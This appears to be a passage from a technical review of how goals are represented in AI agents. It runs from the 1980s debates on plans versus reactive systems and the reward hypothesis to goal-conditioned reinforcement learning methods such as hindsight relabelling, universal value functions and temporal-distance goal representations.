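In the late 1980s, a group of robotics and AI researchers argued that action doesn't need a stored plan. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) criticized the view that a plan is a program that a clever planner writes and a simple executive carries out. Finding such plans quickly becomes intractable as descriptions of actions become more realistic, and other agents and chance events disrupt the plans. A simple executive needs a plan that includes every detail. It also has to work out which real object a symbol such as "block A" refers to, which can take a lot of knowledge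 in a car park or at a luggage carousel. A person going to the kitchen for a pen will pick one up from a desk on the way, but an executive that only checks whether its plan is still working will walk past it.

Their alternative was improvisation, in which the agent decides afresh at every moment what to do. They built Pengi, a program that plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. A fixed network of logic gates, with no memory for plans, connects Pengi's visual system to its simple motor system. Where a planner would give each bee its own symbol, Pengi registers "the bee I am chasing", which may be a different bee a moment later. When no cube is in line with the bee, the penguin can kick one cube against another to line it up, then kick it at the bee.

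Brooks (1987), in *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What to Do*, proposed removing planners. He argued that a planner sits on top of lower-level programs that simply do the right thing, and that the levels above might work the same way. His robots ran layers of simple behaviours, each a small machine with a few states and timers, and some layers could interrupt others. He held that such a system needs no explicit representation of its intentions and that observers attribute purpose to it. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, took the milder position that a robot in an unpredictable environment has to check whether its actions are working, but that a planner with good monitoring could also do this.

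The arguments against plans are stronger than the arguments against goals. Agre and Chapman describe improvised activity as goal-directed, and the phrase "the bee I am chasing" already includes a purpose. The designers had built that purpose into Pengi's perception and wiring, so nobody could swap it for another. Hexmoor and Nute (1992), in *Methods for deciding what to do next and learning*, likewise describe the goals of classical planning as explicit and those of reactive systems as implicit, and they recommend hybrids that can both improvise and plan.

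Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* (1989) defended planning with a counting argument. A universal plan assigns an immediate action to every possible situation. With n independent on-off sensors there are 2ⁿ situations, about a thousand for 10 sensors and a billion for 30, and the circuit needed for an arbitrary universal plan grows at about the same rate. In one of his examples, an agent must stack nine blocks to spell "fruitcake", and the blocks can be arranged in more than 362,880 ways. In another, someone is building a tower while a baby keeps moving the first block. The sensible response could depend on whose baby it is, and might be to carry both blocks at once or to shut the baby in the bathroom. Ginsberg accepted that fast, approximate reactions suit a video game, but thought that an agent limited to them could not improve its choices by thinking for longer.

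Chapman answered in *Penguins Can Make Cake* with Blockhead, a Pengi-style system that solves the fruitcake problem efficiently. Blockhead shows the limit of the counting argument, which applies to arbitrary tables, because useful behaviour usually has regularities that a much smaller mechanism can exploit. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defended universal plans as stored answers that take up space but save time.

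In this debate, people designed the reactions or a program derived them from people's descriptions. Reinforcement learning offered a way to learn them from experience. A finished Q-table is a universal plan in Ginsberg's sense, and it also grows exponentially with the number of sensors. Researchers therefore replaced the table with functions, increasingly neural networks, that give similar answers for similar states. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) recount in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* how reinforcement learning with such networks reached superhuman level at video games, mastered chess and Go, and improved the mathematical reasoning of language models. Ginsberg's point about thinking for longer still partly applies, since the leading chess and Go programs also search ahead.

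### Goal-driven learning

A smaller tradition kept explicit goals and applied them to learning itself. In *A Framework for Goal-Driven Learning*, Ram and Leake (1994) observe that a reasoner with limited time can't learn everything, so it should work out what it needs to know. Their example is a first-time buyer with $500 to spend on a stereo, whose task goal is to get good value. When she tries to plan the purchase, she finds that she doesn't know where to go or what to choose. These failures lead to two learning goals, which are to find out which shops are good and to learn how to judge equipment.

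The learner first examines a record of its own reasoning, finds where it failed and states what it needs to learn. It then picks a way of learning, such as reading reviews, asking other people or taking a stereo apart. If it lacks the time or opportunity, it can store the learning goal and return to it later, for instance when it meets an expert at a party. A Q-learning robot, by contrast, updates the entry for each step it takes, whether or not the information will be useful.

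Ram and Leake acknowledge that the framework brought together research that nobody had yet combined in one system. They also saw that a learner driven only by its goals would notice only what it was looking for, so a learner also needs some learning that no goal directs.

### Can a reward express every goal?

In 2004, Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which Taha quotes in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. The hypothesis holds that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time. If this is right, a designer can replace any goal with a reward without losing any part of the goal.

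Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when it holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between prospects. A history is a sequence of observations and actions, and a prospect gives the probability of each possible history. A Markov reward is one that depends only on the latest step. They prove that some Markov reward, with a suitable discount, reproduces the preferences if and only if these meet five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

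- *Completeness.* Of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence.* A is at least as good as B exactly when a lottery between A and C is at least as good as the same lottery between B and C.
- *Continuity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
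- *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same step t in front of A and B multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

The first four guarantee a utility u, a number for each complete history whose average ranks the prospects. A designer could already turn this into a reward by paying out the change in utility after each step, but the payment might depend on everything that had happened before. The fifth condition removes this dependence. In symbols, it requires

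u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

and the utility of a history then breaks up into one reward per step:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t·h is the step t followed by the history h. The value of 0.9 for cell 3 has this form, with r(t) = 0 and u(h) = 1.

These conditions exclude some goals that people take seriously. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions completeness, because someone may consider happiness and justice impossible to compare, which is different from finding them equally good. Independence fails for some goals with a constraint, such as a delivery robot's goal of making as many deliveries as possible while keeping its average energy balance at zero or above. In an example with numbers from Bowling and colleagues, prospect A gives 0.5 deliveries and a balance of 0, B gives 1 delivery and a balance of −1, and C gives no deliveries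 and a balance of +1. A is better than B because B breaks the constraint. But a fair coin toss between A and C gives an average of 0.25 deliveries and a balance of 0.5, while one between B and C gives 0.5 deliveries and a balance of 0. Both tosses satisfy the constraint, so the one between B and C is better because it gives more deliveries.

### Always moving in the same direction

Abel and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of steps, and proved that each type includes tasks for which no such reward exists. In their simplest example, an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

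The corridor shows why this fails. For "always left" and "always right" to be the only optimal policies from every starting cell, both steps must be optimal in cells 2 and 3. But then a robot that steps right in cell 2 and left in cell 3 also takes only optimal steps and earns just as much, even though it shuttles between the two cells forever. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule that a reward can determine which actions are optimal in each state, and every policy that chooses only among those actions is then optimal too. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

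Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, rewards could express only some of the sets. They provide an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They also show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them, so a designer may need to know where the agent will operate before writing the reward.

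Defenders of the hypothesis can answer the direction example by including the robot's previous direction in the state, along with its cell. A reward of 1 for repeating that direction and 0 for reversing then makes shuttling worse than going straight. Bowling and colleagues trace the original failure to their fifth condition, under which putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference between them but can't reverse their order. The robot's preferences violate this condition because whether a step right or a step left is better depends on which step came before. A richer state also handles some preferences about risk. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses between 0 and 1, and cares mainly about keeping its total steady. It should choose the opposite of what it received, which it can do if its state includes the first reward.

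This answer works well when a small addition to the state is enough. If the whole history has to be added, a learner may never see the same state twice. A richer state also doesn't help with the delivery robot's constraint, because the average energy balance depends on many runs and can't be determined from the record of one. The hypothesis therefore covers a large class of goals, including reaching a cell or moving in a constant direction, but not everything people call a goal.

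### Expressing a goal and representing it

Even where a suitable reward exists, the agent may not represent the goal. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. They separate what Alice wants from how she conveys it to Bob, and reward addresses only the second. Bowling and colleagues likewise prove that certain numbers would rank policies correctly. Their theorem applies equally to the table robot, the target robot and a planner, since all three can follow the same optimal policy.

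Sometimes the agent can't represent the goal at all. Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe more than the agent does. For example, an engineer with a ceiling camera could lower a robot's reward whenever its parcel gets wet. If there were a puddle in cell 3, the robot might learn to avoid that cell and so keep the parcel dry, even without a sensor to tell wet from dry. If the puddle moved to cell 2, the robot would walk through it until it learned from the lower rewards to avoid that cell. Training on rewards might also lead a network to form a goal representation that nobody designed. Abel and colleagues leave open whether reward can produce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

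### Goals that shape perception and reward

In the standard model, the designer fixes the states, actions and rewards before learning begins. Studies of people and other animals suggest that goals influence all three. Molinaro and Collins describe an experiment in which monkeys watched moving coloured dots and, depending on a cue, reported either their colour or their direction. The same dots produced different activity in the prefrontal cortex under the two tasks. In another study, people in a brain scanner imagined using objects to anchor a boat or to start a fire, and activity in several cortical areas varied more with how useful an object was for the current goal than with which object it was.

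Goals affect what counts as a reward in a similar way. When items are more valuable, people asked to choose the best one decide faster, but those asked to choose the worst decide more slowly. People can also learn from new outcomes that have no value of their own, if those outcomes fit their goal. One experiment separates pursuing a goal from seeking rewards efficiently particularly well. Participants had to reach either of two equally distant targets as fast as possible. After they had planned a route to one, a disruption moved some of them closer to the other. These participants typically kept to their original target, even though switching would have been faster. The brain recordings are weaker evidence about goal representation, because they show that a goal changes other representations but not where or how the brain stores the goal itself.

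Amir and colleagues propose a formal account of this dependence. Much as Bowling and colleagues do, they define a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over experiences, but they use it to define the agent's states. Distributions that are equally good for the goal belong to the same "telic" state, from the Greek word for purpose. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat all routes there as one state. If she also wants coffee on the way, that state splits in two, because only some routes pass a café. The agent learns by changing its policy so that its experiences become statistically closer to those in a desirable telic state.

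The idea draws on the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that people group different objects together as cups because all of them serve the purpose of drinking. Amir and colleagues support it with existing studies and theory, and they assume that the agent already has a fixed model of its environment and doesn't need to learn one. When the goal changes, the planner keeps its predicates and the Q-learner keeps the rows of its table, but an agent with telic states would also have to change which experiences it treats as different.

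## Giving the goal to a learned policy as an input

When the engineer moved the goal from cell 5 to cell 1, the Q-learning robot had to relearn its table because every entry was tied to one reward. A learner can avoid this by keeping separate values for each goal and looking up the values for the current goal. Its policy is then goal-conditioned, which means it takes both the state and a goal as inputs. The engineer can send such a robot to cell 1 by changing the goal input, as she could with the target robot, but this robot has learned how to get there from experience instead of following a rule she wrote.

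### Kaelbling's distance table

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, did this with a table. Her algorithm, DG-learning, has no reward function. The agent receives the name of a goal state and tries to reach it in as few steps as possible. Each entry DG(s, a, g) estimates the expected number of steps from state s to goal g if the agent starts with action a and then takes the best actions. A companion paper, Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, defines the correct values recursively. If s = g, the value is 0. Otherwise

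DG(s, a, g) = 1 + Σ T(s, a, s′) min DG(s′, a′, g)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, the sum covers every possible next state, and the minimum covers every action a′ available there. The distance is one step plus the expected distance that remains. Since the agent doesn't know T, it corrects its estimates after each step, much as Q-learning does:

DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α)DG(s, a, g) + α[1 + min DG(s′, a′, g)]

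To act, it looks up the current state and goal and picks the action with the lowest entry.

Where a step leads doesn't depend on where the agent was trying to go. One step can therefore correct the estimates for every goal, which Kaelbling calls all-goals updating. Suppose the robot steps right from cell 3 to cell 4, α is 1, and the estimates for cell 4 are already correct:

| Goal | Fewest steps from cell 4 | New DG(3, right, goal) |
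|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Cell 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Cell 3 | 1 | 0 (already at the goal) |
| Cell 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Cell 5 | 1 | 2 |

If the estimates for cell 2 are also correct, a step left from cell 3 gives 2, 1, 0, 3 and 4 for the same five goals. The robot will now go left from cell 3 to reach cells 1 and 2, and right to reach cells 4 and 5, whichever goal it was pursuing when it took the two steps.

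The extra updates don't speed up learning for the current goal, so they help only when goals change. Kaelbling found that, with changing goals, DG-learning needed about a tenth as much data as ordinary Q-learning. But it takes more time and memory. The work per step grows in proportion to the number of states, although the agent can save time by updating only some goals. The table grows with the square of the number of states. The corridor needs 50 entries instead of 10, but a grid of 1,000 cells with four actions needs 4 million instead of 4,000. Kaelbling reduced these demands with a hierarchy of landmarks. The table also treats each goal as one fully specified state, so it has no entry for "the parcel lies in cell 4", which covers five states.

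### From many value functions to one

A neural network can take a goal as an input without needing a list of every state. In 1990, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Rudolf Huber trained one to move a simulated eye across an image towards a target given by an extra input. Lisa Meeden and colleagues later trained a small robot car to approach or avoid a light, depending on a goal input.

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) gives each goal its own value function, computed as a weighted sum of features from a robot's sensors instead of stored in a table. Each value function belongs to a small learner, called a demon, with its own reward and its own condition for when an attempt ends. All the demons learn at once from the same experience. The robot's actions usually differ from those a given demon's policy would select, so the demons need off-policy learning, which means learning about one policy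 from the actions of another.

In one experiment, the robot spun left and right at random for 100,000 time steps of about a tenth of a second each, while eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading, such as the one from a proximity sensor on the robot's tail. When the researchers gave each demon control in turn, all eight performed close to the best possible level. A single demon that steered the robot while learning needed about 25,000 steps, so training all eight together took as long as training four one after another. In another test, a demon learned to seek a light from about eight and a half hours of random driving. When the robot was placed in the middle of the pen facing away from the light, it typically turned at once and drove to it.

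Horde still needs a separate set of weights for each goal. If it has demons for cells 1 to 4, the engineer has to add and train another for cell 5. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) combines the value functions into one, V(s, g), which takes the state and the goal as inputs. With a reward of 1 for entering the goal and γ = 0.9, V(3, 5) and V(2, 4) are both 0.9 because the goal is two steps away in each case. A network that learns this pattern can estimate V(1, 3) even if it was never trained on that pair.

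The simplest design joins the state and the goal into one input. A factorised design has two networks, one of which turns the state into an embedding φ(s) while the other turns the goal into an embedding ψ(g). The value is their dot product:

V(s, g) ≈ φ₁(s)ψ₁(g) + φ₂(s)ψ₂(g) + …

Schaul and colleagues trained this version in two stages. They put the known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and found short embeddings whose dot products approximately reproduced the table. They then trained the two networks to produce those embeddings from the states and goals. This took about a tenth as many training steps as fitting the values directly. They illustrated the method in a grid of four rooms, using embeddings of three numbers. One number appeared to separate the insides of rooms from their corners, and the other two together appeared to encode the room. Short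 embeddings were enough for choosing good actions, though longer ones predicted the values more accurately.

The main test was whether the function could handle goals that were absent from its training. In a small grid world with deadly lava, it was trained on a random half of the possible goals and gave useful values for the other half. A harder test in the four-room grid used training goals from three rooms and test goals from the fourth. On a scale where random movement scores 0 and the best policy scores 100%, the function scored 24%, give or take 8 points. It had learned something about reaching the fourth room, but it was far from reliable there. The task was also easier because the training included states in that room and the states and goals had the same features.

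Schaul and colleagues then moved to the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, using each pellet's position as a goal. They trained 150 demons and used 29 of them to train one universal function. For five pellets whose demons were not among those 29, the function's values resembled those of the pellets' own demons. The researchers called the resulting play decent but gave no score.

### Learning from missed goals

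Giving the goal to the network doesn't help if the agent hardly ever reaches a goal. If every step earns −1 until the agent arrives, an agent that never arrives sees only −1 and has no reason to prefer one action over another. In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) show that in a noisy environment with n dimensions, the chance of ending within ε of a target is roughly proportional to εⁿ. In six dimensions, halving the tolerance therefore makes success about 64 times rarer. In their experiments, a universal value function trained only on the original goals stopped learning at six dimensions.

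Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, compare the situation to learning hockey. A player whose shot misses on the right has still learned how to score in a net placed further to the right. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Choose a goal g and a starting state, run the current policy with g as its input, and record the episode.
2. Store each step with g and the reward it earned.
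3. Choose one or more goals that the episode did reach, recompute the rewards as if they had been the goal all along, and store the steps again with the new labels.
4. Train the network on a random sample of stored steps, using an off-policy algorithm such as Q-learning.

In the corridor, a robot in cell 2 might receive the goal "cell 5", walk left, right and right, and run out of time in cell 3. It gets a reward of −1 for each step. If the program relabels the walk with cell 3 as the goal, the rewards become −1, −1 and 0. For this goal, stepping right from cell 2 has a value of 0, while stepping left has a value of −1 or lower. The robot has learned from the failed walk that stepping right is the better way to get from cell 2 to cell 3.

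Relabelling requires a goal-achievement function that the program can apply to goals nobody gave the agent, and a way to find a goal that a given state satisfies. For goals of the form "the parcel lies in cell z", the program only has to look up where the parcel is. An agent rewarded by a person watching it couldn't relabel its experience without access to that person's criterion.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on strings of n bits. The agent can flip one bit at a time and has to turn a random string into a random target string. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so a learner that has to find the target by chance will almost never reach it. A deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table, solved the task for up to 13 bits. With relabelling, it easily solved the task for up to 50. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) reports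 that the plain network failed at 8 bits, while the version with relabelling learned well. The limit evidently depends on the set-up, but both studies found a large advantage for relabelling.

The other tests used a simulated robot arm with seven joints. It had to push a box to a position on a table, hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. The goal was the target position, and the only feedback was whether the object was close enough to it. The basic learning algorithm solved none of the tasks, and adding a bonus for visiting new states produced some progress only on sliding. With relabelling, the same algorithm solved all three almost perfectly. The best version relabelled each step with four or eight later states from the same episode. Relabelling also helped when only one target mattered, though training on many targets was still faster.

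A more obvious remedy is to reward the arm for bringing the object closer to the target. The researchers tried several such rewards, and the arm failed all three tasks with each, with or without relabelling. They noticed that the arm sometimes learned not to touch the box because it was penalised for moving it the wrong way.

To help the arm learn to lift the box, half of the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) found that relabelling always failed at this task without such a start. Relabelling can use only outcomes that occurred, so an arm that never lifts the box produces no examples of a box in the air. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that the arm could learn without this start if some targets were on the table. When they transferred the lifting policy to a physical robot, it succeeded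 in two of five trials. They traced the failures to small errors in the estimated position of the box and retrained the policy with random noise in its observations, after which it succeeded in all five trials. Five trials are too few to measure reliability, but they show that the policy could work outside the simulator.

### Relabelling lucky outcomes

Relabelling treats an action's outcome as something the action can reliably produce, even if it happened by luck. Suppose the corridor had a chute that drops the robot into a random cell and disables it. The chute takes the robot to cell 5 only one time in five, but relabelling stores every drop as a success for whichever cell the robot lands in. The relabelled records contain no failures, so the chute looks like a good way to reach any cell.

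Blier and Ollivier studied an action of this kind and proved that relabelling overestimates its value. In their experiment, the agent learned to take it every time. They also proved that relabelling introduces no bias if each action has only one possible outcome and every goal can be reached from every starting state. Many simulated robot tasks meet these conditions, which helps explain why the method worked so well on them.

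*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) describes the effect as a survivorship bias and compares it to a tendency to run red lights. In the paper's example, a robot can take a long, safe path or a short one through a spot that has a 75% chance of stopping it. A robot trained with relabelling chose the short path and reached the goal less often than one trained by ordinary Q-learning. The paper's correction estimates how likely the agent was to reach the new goal before and after each step, and gives less weight in training to lucky steps that made the goal much more likely. In tests on random environments, this counteracted the bias and kept the speed of relabelling, although the agent has to learn the extra probabilities.

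### Imitating past actions

Once a program has relabelled an episode, it can treat the actions as a demonstration of how to reach the new goal. Goal-conditioned supervised learning does this without rewards or a value function. It trains the policy to raise the average of

log π(aₜ | sₜ, g = sₜ₊ₖ)

where π is the probability that the policy gives to the action actually taken at time t, and the goal is the state the agent reached k steps later. The agent then collects new episodes with the improved policy and repeats the process. *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning* (2019), which introduced the method, reports that it often outperformed more complex reinforcement learning algorithms and was not sensitive to its settings. Its weak point was exploration, since the agent discovered new states mainly through the randomness of its own policy.

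Imitation also copies detours. When the robot walked left, right and right from cell 2, it took both actions in cell 2 before ending in cell 3. A policy trained on this walk alone would step left half the time when its goal was cell 3, whereas the value learner had already ranked right above left. Over many walks, the policy's preference for right grows because stepping right reaches cell 3 in time more often. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning with Sub-Goal Prediction* (2023) points out that more training examples come from short stretches of an episode than from long ones. Nearby goals therefore get more examples than distant ones.

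The target can also be a return, meaning a total reward. The decision transformer, which Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses the type of network found in language models. It learns from recorded episodes to predict each action from the recent states and actions and the total reward still to come. A user then enters a desired return, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. This return can count as a goal in Rolf and Asada's sense because it sets a level to achieve. But the network has only learned which actions went with which returns, so asking for more than any recorded episode earned may not produce better behaviour.

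Both kinds of imitation can fail when the solution is spread over several episodes. Suppose the records contain one walk from cell 1 to cell 3 and another from cell 3 to cell 5. No example pairs cell 1 with the goal "cell 5", so goal-conditioned imitation has no action to imitate for that pair. If reaching cell 5 gives a reward of 1, the walk from cell 1 has a return of 0, so a return-conditioned policy has no example of getting a return of 1 from cell 1. Q-learning with a goal input can combine the two walks. For the goal "cell 5", updates on the second walk give cell 3 a value above 0, and updates on the first walk then carry that value back to cell 1.

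An imitating network might still get it right by generalising from similar cases, but its training objective doesn't require it to combine the walks. This matters most when the set of records is fixed, because an agent that can collect more data may eventually walk from cell 1 to cell 5 by chance and create the missing example. Imitation also has the same problem with luck, because a robot that copies successful walks will copy the use of the chute without counting the times this failed.

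### Which methods remain in use

Hindsight relabelling and goal inputs are both still standard. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, call hindsight experience replay the "ubiquitous" form of relabelling when the reward only marks success. *GCHR* (2025) builds a new method on it. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trains a value function of the kind Schaul and colleagues proposed, whose input joins the state and goal coordinates. Supervised imitation is also still developing. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) keeps the relabelled goals as positive examples and adds negative feedback when the outcome differs from the original goal.

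Kaelbling's all-goals updating had largely fallen out of use because relabelling every step with every goal took too much computation. Matthews and colleagues revived it with a network that takes only the state as input and outputs a value for every goal and action at once. For the corridor, it would output ten numbers for each cell, and the robot would use the two for its current goal. With 512 goals, training was 34% slower than updating one goal per step. Relabelling each step 512 times was 264 times slower than the new method.

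One test of the all-goals network used a version of Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode. The goals range from collecting one piece of wood to making a diamond pickaxe. Many states satisfy each goal, and one state can satisfy several goals, whereas hindsight relabelling usually assumes that each state achieves a single goal. The all-goals network clearly outperformed hindsight relabelling on the full set of 512 goals, but did worse on a simpler game with 136 goals.

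The all-goals network also did worse than other methods on some easy goals. Matthews and colleagues attribute this to the goal coming in late. The network has to compute values for all 512 goals when the agent needs only one, while a network with a goal input can devote all its computation to the current goal. They got the best results by training both kinds together. For example, a network with a goal input never learned to collect coal when trained alone. The all-goals network collected it now and then, which gave the other network successful episodes to learn from, and that network became much better at it than the all-goals network. The approach needs a limited list of goals, so for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the researchers replaced the continuous range of target positions with a grid. The method beat the alternatives in the smaller maze and roughly matched hindsight relabelling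 in the larger one.

### Changing the goal input

A goal-conditioned policy passes the first two of the three tests by design. Anyone who knows the encoding can read the goal from the input, and an engineer can replace it without changing the network's weights. The all-goals network passes them too, although its goal only selects which outputs to use and is never an input to the network. With Horde, the engineer can switch between existing demons, but a new goal requires more training.

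Whether the policy passes the third test, that its behaviour follows the new goal, depends on its training. Blier and Ollivier note that Q-learning with a goal input is mathematically equivalent to ordinary Q-learning with the goal added to the state. The network receives the goal as a few more numbers and may not learn to use them. If every training episode had the goal "cell 5", and nobody relabelled the episodes, the network could learn to step right and ignore the goal input. Overwriting the 5 with a 2 would then not change its behaviour, as with the unused number in the table robot's memory. Training on many goals prevents this because the right action in a given state varies with the goal.

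The robot arm is the best evidence that such training works. Its target position varied at random from episode to episode, and the arm still succeeded almost every time, which it could not have done by ignoring the input. But the test targets came from the same range as the training targets. Performance can fall much lower for goals in an unfamiliar area, as the 24% score in the fourth room shows. Agents can also fail on familiar goals. In the Craftax experiments, most episodes ended without the agent reaching its goal, even though every goal it received had occurred at least once in training.

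A return-conditioned policy does less well on this test. Someone can read and change the requested return, but if every reward in the records came from entering cell 5, no return corresponds to "go to cell 2".

When a planner fails to reach a new goal, an engineer can check the goal formula and the action model separately. A goal-conditioned network, however, uses the same weights to process the goal and choose the route. If a robot goes to cell 3 when its goal input is cell 2, the network may be treating that input as a different cell, or it may have learned a wrong action along the route. Testing the robot from several starting cells can help distinguish these errors. If it always stops in cell 3, the network is probably treating the input as the wrong cell. A wrong action is more likely if the robot fails from only some starting cells.

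## Representing a goal by its distance from other states

A goal-conditioned policy usually receives its goal in the same form as its observations, such as coordinates or a camera image. Goals that look alike in this form may require very different actions. Ghosh, Gupta and Levine (2018), in *Learning Actionable Representations with Goal-Conditioned Policies*, give the example of a car and three houses. Houses A and B are close together, but the road to A is different from the one that leads to B and C. They therefore compare goals by the actions needed to reach them. They give a trained goal-conditioned policy each of two goals from many starting states, and measure the distance between the goals by how much the policy's action probabilities differ. By this measure B is close to C and far from A. The drawback is that the policy must first be trained to reach the goals.

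Images can mislead in the same way. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a button switches its own light and the lights directly next to it. On a three-by-three board, pressing the middle button changes five lights. A board that differs from the original only in its middle light looks much more like the original, but reaching it takes five presses, one on the middle button and one on each of its four neighbours.

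### Temporal distance

The temporal distance d(s, g) is the smallest expected number of steps the agent needs to get from state s to state g. Kaelbling's DG-learning estimated this same distance in its table. In the corridor, d(2, 5) is 3.

The distance can depend on the direction of travel. Suppose a door between cells 3 and 4 now lets the robot move only to the right, and a new passage takes it from cell 5 to cell 1 in one step. Then d(3, 4) is 1 but d(4, 3) is 4, because the robot has to go through cells 5, 1 and 2. Without the passage, d(4, 3) would be infinite.

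Temporal distances also obey the triangle inequality. For any three states s, w and g,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

A route through w can't be shorter than the shortest route, and the two lengths are equal when w lies on a shortest route. A quasimetric is a distance that obeys this rule, called the triangle inequality, but may differ between directions. The rule lets a program combine separate experiences. If it has walked from cell 1 to cell 3 and, on another occasion, from cell 3 to cell 5, taking four steps in total, it can infer that d(1, 5) is at most 4. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) distinguishes methods that build the inequality into the network, methods that apply it in their updates, and methods that search over learned distances when the agent acts.

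A value function contains the same information on a different scale. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, discounted by γ for every step including the last, the best achievable value from d steps away is V = γᵈ, so d = log V / log γ. With γ = 0.9, a value of 0.729 means that the goal is three steps away. The conversion is exact only if the outcome of every action is certain. For example, a route that takes either one or five steps, with equal probability, takes three on average, but its average discounted value is 0.745, which converts to a distance of 2.8.

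### Learning distances from experience

Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced contrastive reinforcement learning in 2022. It turns goal reaching into a matching problem. One network converts the current state and action into an embedding, another converts the goal into an embedding, and a score f(s, a, g) measures how well the two match. For each recorded step, the program takes one goal that the agent reached later in the same episode and several goals from other episodes. Training lowers the average of

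−log [exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gⱼ)]

where gᵢ is the goal from the same episode and the sum covers all the candidates. Suppose the robot steps right from cell 3 and later reaches cell 5, and the only other candidate is cell 1. If the scores for cells 5 and 1 are 2 and 0, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Training reduces the loss by raising the first score or lowering the second. The policy then learns to choose actions with high scores. Like hindsight relabelling, the method takes its goals from states the agent actually reached.

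The score is related to the chance of visiting the goal soon. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, define this chance as

(1 − γ)(p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + …)

where pₜ is the probability of being at the goal after exactly t steps. In a version that trains a classifier to tell the two kinds of goals apart, the ideal score is, up to a constant, the logarithm of this chance divided by how common the goal is in the records. How common the goal is doesn't depend on the action, so the action with the highest score is the one most likely to lead to the goal soon. However, the chance reflects how the agent behaved when it produced the records. If the robot often wandered left before going right, cell 5 would get a lower score than its true distance deserves.

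Quasimetric reinforcement learning, which Tongzhou Wang, Antonio Torralba and others proposed in 2023, aims to learn the shortest distance itself. It uses a network whose outputs obey the triangle inequality whatever its weights are. Training pushes states as far apart as possible while keeping the distance covered by each recorded step to at most 1. In the corridor, four recorded steps connect cell 1 to cell 5, so the triangle inequality limits the distance between them to 4, and training raises it to that limit. With the one-way door in place, no recorded step leads from cell 4 to cell 3, so the distance from cell 4 to cell 3 also rises to 4, the length of the way round.

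*TLDR* (2024) uses the same constrained training and rewards the agent whenever an action brings it closer to its goal, so the agent gets feedback long before it arrives. But it measures distance as a straight line between two embeddings, which is the same in both directions, so it could not represent the one-way door correctly.

### Dual goal representations

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, go a step further and describe the goal by its temporal distances from all the states:

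φ(g) = [d(s₁, g), d(s₂, g), …, d(sₙ, g)]

In the corridor without the door, cell 4 becomes (3, 2, 1, 0, 1). A large environment has too many states for a full list, but a program can measure the distances from a few landmarks. With landmarks at cells 1 and 5, goal cell 4 becomes (3, 1), because it is three steps from cell 1 and one step from cell 5. The other cells become (0, 4), (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 0), so these two landmarks are enough to tell all five cells apart. A single landmark at cell 3 could not distinguish cell 2 from cell 4, because both are one step away from it.

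Park and colleagues prove that a policy that receives only the current state and the full list φ(g) can do as well as the best policy that receives the goal itself. They prove this by constructing such a policy. For each action, the policy looks up the distances of the states the action could lead to and averages γᵈ over them. Since γᵈ is the optimal value of each state, the action with the highest average is optimal. A robot in cell 2 with the list (3, 2, 1, 0, 1) finds a distance of 3 if it steps left to cell 1 and a distance of 1 if it steps right to cell 3, so it steps right.

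The proof assumes discrete states and actions, exact distances from every state, and a policy that can determine where each action leads. It shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that a network will learn it from data or that estimated distances from a few landmarks are enough.

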